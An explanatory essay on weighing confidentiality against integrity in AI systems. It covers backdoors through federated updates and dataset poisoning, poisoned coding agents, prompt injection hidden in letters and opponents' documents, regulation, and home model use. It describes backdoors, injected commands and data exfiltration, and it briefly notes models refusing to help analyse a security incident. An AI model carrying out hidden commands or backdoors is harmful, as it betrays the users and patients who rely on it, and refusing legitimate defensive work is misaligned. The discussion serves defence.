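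Robust methods such as the median work best when honest updates resemble one another, according to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026). A children's hospital might send a very different update because its patients are different, and the median would ignore it. Examining the hospital's records might show that the update was honest, but federated learning is meant to let participants keep their records private.

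Cryptography offers another way out. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret number is true without revealing the number. Hospitals can use such proofs to show that their hidden updates are within an agreed limit, *B*:

1. Each hospital publishes a commitment to its update, a code that hides the update but prevents the hospital from changing it later.
2. It sends its masked update with a proof that this is the update it committed to and that every number in it lies between −*B* and *B*.
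3. The server checks the proofs and rejects any update that fails. The other hospitals help it cancel the leftover random numbers, and it adds up the rest.

With a limit of 2, the malicious hospital can no longer send 100, but sending 2 still makes the mean 1.1 instead of 1. More generally, *m* malicious hospitals out of *n* can move the mean by at most 2*Bm* ÷ *n*. That may be enough to plant a backdoor if the attacker spreads it over dozens of rounds in small updates that all pass the check.

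The proofs can also take a lot of computation, because an update contains a number for every weight it changes. If proving the limit took a millisecond per number, an illustrative figure, each hospital would need about 17 minutes for a million numbers and nearly 12 days for a billion, in every round. Proving a limit on a few random combinations of the numbers takes much less computation, but leaves a small chance of missing an oversized update. The hospitals can also reduce the work by training only a small add-on to the model, which has far fewer weights. Dang and colleagues point out that secure aggregation adds communication and computation even without such proofs, which is a particular problem for small battery-powered devices.

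The hospitals could instead send their updates to a server with attestation, which could compute the median in protected memory so no one would see the individual updates. They would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine.

### Secrecy that gets in the way of auditing

Auditors, like the server in federated learning, need to see information that others want to keep confidential. If a developer published its training data, anyone could search it for poisoned examples, but this would also expose any private records and give competitors a valuable dataset for free.

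The developer could let an auditor inspect the data in confidence. It could publish a hash of the dataset before training, which reveals nothing readable but lets the auditor check later that nobody has swapped the files. Even then, the auditor can read only a small part of the data. Banerjee and Aarne note that looking at samples becomes less effective as datasets grow. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned and the auditor examines a million at random, the chance that the sample includes even one poisoned document is

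1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%,

and she still has to recognise it. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to keep auditable provenance records, which would let her concentrate on the least trustworthy sources. Such records reveal less than the data itself, although competitors would still like to see them.

Keeping a model's weights confidential also makes its integrity harder to check. Questioning the model from outside can easily miss a secret loyalty, and tools such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner need the weight file. But each auditing firm that receives a copy of the file is another place it could be stolen from.

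The auditors could more safely work on the developer's computers, under the same controls as its staff. They could also send their tests to the developer and receive only the results, but a dishonest developer could run them on a clean model. Attestation could rule this out by proving which weights the test software had loaded.

Training with differential privacy can also make an audit harder. It reduces memorisation, so a scanner that relies on memorised text would have less to find. This may not matter if an attacker poisons very few records, because the same training would weaken the backdoor. But if the attacker poisons enough records to overcome the noise, the backdoor might also be harder for the scanner to detect.

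Keeping queries private can hide both attacks on a model and misuse of it. Anthropic says it used internet addresses and account details, among other evidence, to identify the companies it accused of copying Claude. A provider that kept no records and couldn't read its users' messages would find it much harder to detect such copying, or a customer using the model to write malware.

Deleting queries also makes it harder to repair the damage from an attack. Suppose the hospital deletes every triage query after 30 days, then learns that referral letters have contained hidden commands for nine months. It can check only the last 30 days of queries. For the other eight months, it can't tell which patients got the wrong rating, so it can't call them back. If it had kept every query, it could find those patients, but anyone who broke in could read nine months of medical notes.

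The hospital can reduce this conflict by keeping less information about each case. A record with the patient's number, the rating, the model version and a hash of the referral letter would show which ratings came from which model. The hospital can also use the hash to confirm that the model read a particular letter, but only if the letter is still in the patient's chart. The hospital could keep the full queries encrypted and split the key between its privacy officer and its head of security, so that neither can read them alone.

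A chatbot company could also run an automatic misuse check on a protected server, where the software can read messages but the staff can't. The staff would see only the conversations that the software flagged. With 10 million conversations a day and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, they would still read about 10,000 innocent ones a day.

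## What companies and individuals should protect first

A hospital can't both delete its triage queries after 30 days and keep nine months of them for tracing bad ratings. It has to decide which property matters more for that system. To start, it can write down the worst leak and the worst corruption that could plausibly happen, then compare them with five questions:

1. Who acts on the output? An error does most damage if software acts on it before anyone has read it. Schneier on Security points out that people sometimes notice integrity failures that an autonomous system would miss or even make worse.
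2. How soon would somebody notice an error? A program that won't run shows its fault the same day, but a subtle security flaw can stay hidden for months.
3. Can anyone reverse the damage? This applies to leaks as well as errors.
4. How sensitive are the inputs? They include everything the model can reach, such as a mailbox, as well as what users type.
5. How many people share the model? Corruption spreads to everyone who relies on the same weights. A leak spreads as widely only if everyone's data is in one place, such as the provider's log.

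One answer can outweigh the other four, so the answers shouldn't be scored and added up. A better rule is to put integrity first if an error would probably do irreversible harm before anyone noticed it. Confidentiality comes first if a competent person would catch most errors in time and a leak would do lasting harm. If both failures could do lasting harm, the company needs basic protection against both, and can then compare expected losses to decide how to spend the rest of its budget.

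### Four companies

All four companies here are hypothetical.

| | Bank's coding agent | Hospital's triage model | Law firm's document assistant | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the output | Engineers approve the code, then computers run it | A nurse, within minutes | A lawyer, after reading the draft | Customers, their agents and the laboratory's own researchers |
| When someone notices an error | Perhaps after months | Perhaps too late for the patient | Usually before the draft leaves the firm | Perhaps after months |
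| Whether anyone can reverse it | Partly | Not if a patient dies | Usually | Partly for tampering, never for leaked weights |
| How sensitive the inputs are | Moderately | Very | Very | Very |
| Who shares the model | The supplier's other customers | One hospital's patients | The firm's lawyers and clients | Millions of people |
| What comes first | Integrity | Integrity | Confidentiality | Confidentiality for the weights, integrity for training |

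The bank's engineers approve every change, but their approval may be a weaker check than it looks. In the 2028 scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the poisoned agent writes code with flaws such as mistakes in rare login cases and errors that depend on the timing of two operations. Such flaws are hard to spot in review. Major banks deploy the code, and the attackers gain administrator access to financial transaction systems. A thief could learn something from the bank's source code, but a well-designed payment system should stay secure even if outsiders have read its code. The bank still has to keep passwords out of the files the agent reads.

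The hospital's nurse can overrule a bad rating, but only if she looks closely at the patient. A patient the model wrongly rated as minor may sit in the waiting room for hours without being examined. If nurses wrote down their own rating before seeing the model's, they would catch more errors. Protecting integrity would then be less urgent, but the medical records would still need strong protection.

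The law firm's ranking depends on its lawyers reading what they sign. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. A firm whose lawyers don't do this reading should rank integrity higher. Even a careful firm has to consider tampering, because many of its documents come from opponents, who have a motive to hide commands in them. EchoLeak showed that such a command can make an assistant send out confidential files, so screening opponents' documents also protects the firm's secrets.

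A frontier laboratory should decide for each asset whether confidentiality or integrity matters more. Confidentiality comes first for weights, because nobody can recall them once they leak. Integrity comes first for training code and data, since a hidden behaviour would reach every customer and perhaps the laboratory's next model. If the laboratory publishes a model, its weights are no longer secret, so integrity comes first for them too. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that the developer can't monitor or restrict what people do with the weights after publication.

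### Official guidance on data

The most detailed official advice on these problems is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA urged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it.

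The guidance lists ten practices without ranking integrity against confidentiality. Recording where data came from, checking hashes and signing every revision mainly protect integrity. Encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques and secure deletion mainly protect confidentiality, and the other three practices serve both. But the detailed chapters deal with bad data from suppliers, deliberate poisoning and data drift (a change over time in the data a model receives). These are all mainly integrity problems, at least if integrity is defined broadly.

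The agencies describe a cheap attack on public datasets that are only lists of web addresses. When a listed site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace the content. They say that roughly $1,000 often buys enough of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that $60 can be enough for one collection of images. A cheap defence is for whoever compiles the list to publish a hash of every item and for developers to discard any download that doesn't match.

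Other parts of the guidance are weaker. For example, it suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few. Later the same year, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor barely grew with the amount of clean data.

The hospital should investigate both gradual and abrupt changes in the system's performance. The guidance also says that a gradual change probably means drift and an abrupt one probably means an attack, but one of its own examples of drift, a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, would cause an abrupt change. And an attacker could cause a gradual change by adding false visits to the hospital's records a few at a time. The guidance recommends continuous monitoring in health care so that staff find drift before it affects patients.

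The agencies advise buyers of a ready-made model to ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. Because this covers only known problems, a developer who never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it. The agencies also want developers to provide evidence that their filters work, which would be more informative for the buyer.

### Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice on open-weight models

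In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. These companies may have to supply protections that a closed model's provider would normally run. According to Help Net Security, the guidance divides the risks into five categories and 30 types. It warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without lowering its performance on ordinary tasks. A buyer who tests only that performance could therefore miss the change.

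If a model has no signature, the two companies advise the buyer to record its integrity as an open risk. After deployment, the buyer should watch for newly reported vulnerabilities and changes to the site that distributes the model. Retraining may come too late to stop a new attack, so they recommend defenses outside the model that a company can update quickly, such as input filters, access limits and human oversight.

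NVIDIA and Microsoft both profit when businesses run their own models, because NVIDIA sells the chips and Microsoft rents out computers and sells security products. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* reports that NVIDIA has urged policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". NVIDIA also expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The magazine adds that in December NVIDIA launched tools for testing models, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners. If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA will help define the risks, supply the tests and own the site where many people download the models.

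This is a reason to be careful with the guidance's claim that openness alone doesn't determine how risky a system is. The claim is reasonable but also convenient for both companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes NVIDIA's related argument that openness favours defenders over attackers. El Economista's *Anthropic responde a alianza para impulsar modelos de pesos abiertos* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory evaluations of the most capable models before release, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest too. The advice to check signatures doesn't depend on who is right, and following it takes very little effort.

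### Turning a ranking into spending

Checking provenance before purchase is worthwhile in all four cases. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, has proposed a framework for model signing, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) introduced signing for the company's own catalogue. The bank buys its coding agent as an online service, so it never receives a file to check. It can still use the contract to ask the supplier where the training data came from, who can change the weights and how soon the supplier would report tampering.

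Updates need approval because a new version may behave differently. An Entrepreneur contributor argues in *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* that a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it, while a provider's update can force a customer to repeat all its tests. The hospital could run each new version on 300 past emergencies. If the model underrates none of them, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the model would underrate fewer than 1% of similar cases, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This test would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, so the hospital also needs to know where the update came from. The NSA and its partners say new training data and user feedback call for fresh checks too.

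Rollback means returning to a version that worked. The hospital should keep its last approved model, and its nurses should practise working without a model. The newsletter siliconsandstudio advises company boards to measure how long it takes to replace a model under stress. If a tampered model costs a company $100,000 a day, replacing it in two days instead of 30 saves $2.8 million.

Logging is especially valuable to the bank. Suppose, with invented figures, that its agent writes 10,000 changes a month and that 4% of them affect payments or logins. After nine months, the bank learns that the agent was compromised. If it has recorded which model wrote each change, it can pick out the 3,600 most dangerous ones. At an hour each, 24 reviewers could check them in about a month. Without the record, the bank can't tell the agent's code from its engineers' and has to suspect everything, as happens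 in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. The law firm has to be more careful with logs, because a complete record of its lawyers' questions is also a collection of clients' secrets.

A second source is another model that a company can use to check the first or replace it. When Hugging Face needed help analysing the attack on its systems in July 2026, leading American models refused, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. For the bank, a model from a different company could review changes to payment code, although both models may miss the same flaw. For the law firm, a second supplier would be another place where documents could leak.

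| | Pay for first | Pay for next | Can probably wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Independent human review of code that moves money or checks identity | Logs of which model wrote what, and a second model as reviewer | Hiding ordinary source code from the supplier |
| Hospital | Testing of updates and a practised fallback | Logs that link ratings to model versions, and controls on who can edit records | A second model |
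| Law firm | Separate storage for each client and short retention periods | Screening of opponents' documents | A second supplier |
| Frontier laboratory | Isolation of the weights, and approval by two people of changes to training | Provenance records and outside audits | Hiding token scores from customers |

The law firm can also adopt the rule in the NSA guidance that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. A summary of a client's secret merger plan is then as restricted as the plan. The rule resembles Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down and, like that ban, can restrict information that doesn't need protection. If a lawyer asks only for the date of the next hearing, the answer gets the same restrictions as the file it came from, even if the date is public.

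The laboratory has more to pay for than the other three. Banerjee and Aarne group its defences against tampering into securing the computers, auditing the data, auditing the models and watching for bad behaviour after release. The last is included because the laboratory may never be certain that its model has not been tampered with. They consider all four underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will be enough to get the necessary work funded.

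### What the law encourages companies to protect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects integrity as well as confidentiality. Article 4(12) counts the accidental or unlawful alteration, loss or destruction of personal data as a breach, along with its disclosure. Article 5(1)(f) requires appropriate security under the heading "integrity and confidentiality". Article 5(1)(d) also requires personal data to be accurate, which is integrity in the broad sense. If a clerk wrongly records that a patient has no allergies, the hospital must take reasonable steps to correct the entry, even though nobody tampered with it.

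These rules apply less clearly to a backdoor in the triage model, because it alters the weights, which may not count as personal data. Article 32 is a better fit because it requires companies to secure the integrity of systems that process personal data. Once the backdoor puts a false rating in Anna's chart, the accuracy rule probably applies too. The GDPR is less relevant to the bank's coding agent, since a flaw in payment software may involve no personal data until someone uses the flaw to steal it. EU banks are also subject to a digital resilience law that has applied since January 2025 and covers both the integrity and the confidentiality of their data.

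The EU AI Act deals with integrity more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. Where appropriate, their security measures must address data poisoning, tampered pre-trained models and attacks on confidentiality. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, which supports the hospital's plan to practise without its model.

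Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems for credit assessment and emergency triage. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance harder than expected. According to a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), the rest of the Act kept its general starting date of August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates.

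The amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The accuracy and robustness requirements remain separate, so a secure system that gives bad answers can still break the law. The amendment does not change the GDPR.

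For at least 16 months, a hospital in the EU has a legal duty to protect its patients' records but no duty under Article 15 to protect its triage model from poisoning. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company that fails to meet Article 15, the maximum will be €15 million or 3%.

Enforcement probably favours confidentiality over integrity, even where the law treats them equally. A company must normally report a serious breach, but it can't report an alteration it hasn't noticed. A leak is easier to discover because the stolen data may turn up for sale. In 2020 the UK's data regulator fined British Airways £20 million after attackers altered code on its website to copy customers' card details. The exposure of personal data led to the fine, even though the attack began with tampering.

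In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed an accuracy complaint against OpenAI with Norway's regulator, saying ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. He could complain because he had asked the chatbot about himself, but most people will never see what a model tells others about them. Two cases can't prove a pattern, and a count of fines by type of breach would be better evidence.

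Liability for injuries, by contrast, gives companies a reason to protect integrity. A patient harmed by a bad rating can sue the hospital even if nothing leaked. A new EU directive also treats software put on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product, so people injured by a defective model can claim compensation without proving negligence. They still have to show that the model was defective and caused the injury, which may be hard for a patient who was already ill.

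### What individuals should protect first

An individual can't audit a chatbot's training data or negotiate a contract with its provider, but can choose what to tell the chatbot and what to let it do. The five questions are still useful, and the answers depend on what the person uses the model for.

Confidentiality usually comes first in an intimate conversation. Someone who writes about an affair can take days to think over the chatbot's advice, discuss it with a friend or ignore it. If his wife or employer reads the conversation, he can't undo that. He can leave out names, turn off training on his chats and delete the conversation. Integrity comes first for someone in a crisis who may act on an answer at once, because a harmful reply could be worse than a leak.

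It is harder to decide whether integrity or confidentiality comes first in health questions. In her message about the chest pain, Anna can leave out her manager and the city she is flying to without affecting the answer. But if she leaves out the HIV and the tablets to protect her privacy, the chatbot may miss the cause of her pain. The flight itself may also matter, since pain on breathing in can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. Integrity comes first here because a falsely reassuring answer could kill her. She should mention the flight and the medical details, leave out her manager and the city, and call a doctor whatever the chatbot says. For a question about a mild rash, she might reasonably choose privacy and accept a vaguer answer.

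Integrity also comes first for an assistant that can read email and make payments, because a command hidden in a message could make it send money or forward private emails. Users can't fix the model's vulnerability to such commands, but they can limit what a hijacked assistant can do. For example, giving it a card with a $200 monthly limit caps losses through that card at $200 a month. Forwarding a private email can't be undone, unlike a fraudulent payment, which a bank may reverse.

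Access to the mailbox may be more dangerous than access to the card, because many websites reset forgotten passwords by emailing a link. Someone who controls the assistant could use those links to take over the user's other accounts. The user could let the assistant draft emails but not send them. If that is too slow, he could have it ask before it emails a new address. If ten of his 200 emails a month go to new addresses, he has to approve only those ten, which is few enough to read properly. This rule doesn't stop a false message to someone he already knows.

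### Running a model at home

A downloaded model keeps the user's questions away from its developer. Straight Arrow reports that South Korea temporarily removed the DeepSeek chatbot from its app stores over claims that the company had sent users' data to China without consent. Someone who runs DeepSeek's published weights offline at home doesn't send the company any data. siliconsandstudio says no public evidence shows a backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model, though a well-made one would be hard to find.

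With a hosted chatbot, the provider has to make sure that it is running the right model, and it can repair a fault for everyone at once. At home, the user has to do this work:

1. He goes to the developer's own website and follows its link to the model, because a search may lead to an impostor's page.
2. He computes the file's hash and compares it with the one the developer has published, or checks the signature if there is one.
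3. He chooses a file format that holds only weights and can't run a program when it loads.
4. He blocks the software's internet access and doesn't let the model use his email or files.
5. He keeps the old file when he tries a new version, so that he can go back to it.

These checks don't show how the developer trained the model. The user's copy also doesn't update automatically, so if researchers find a flaw in the model, he has to learn about it and replace the file himself.

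Many home users can't complete even the second step. The original file is often too large for a home computer, so they download a copy that a volunteer has compressed, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. A user who has never run the original can't tell whether compression has weakened its safeguards. A small model that the developer has compressed and signed is safer, even if a volunteer's copy of a larger model gives better answers.
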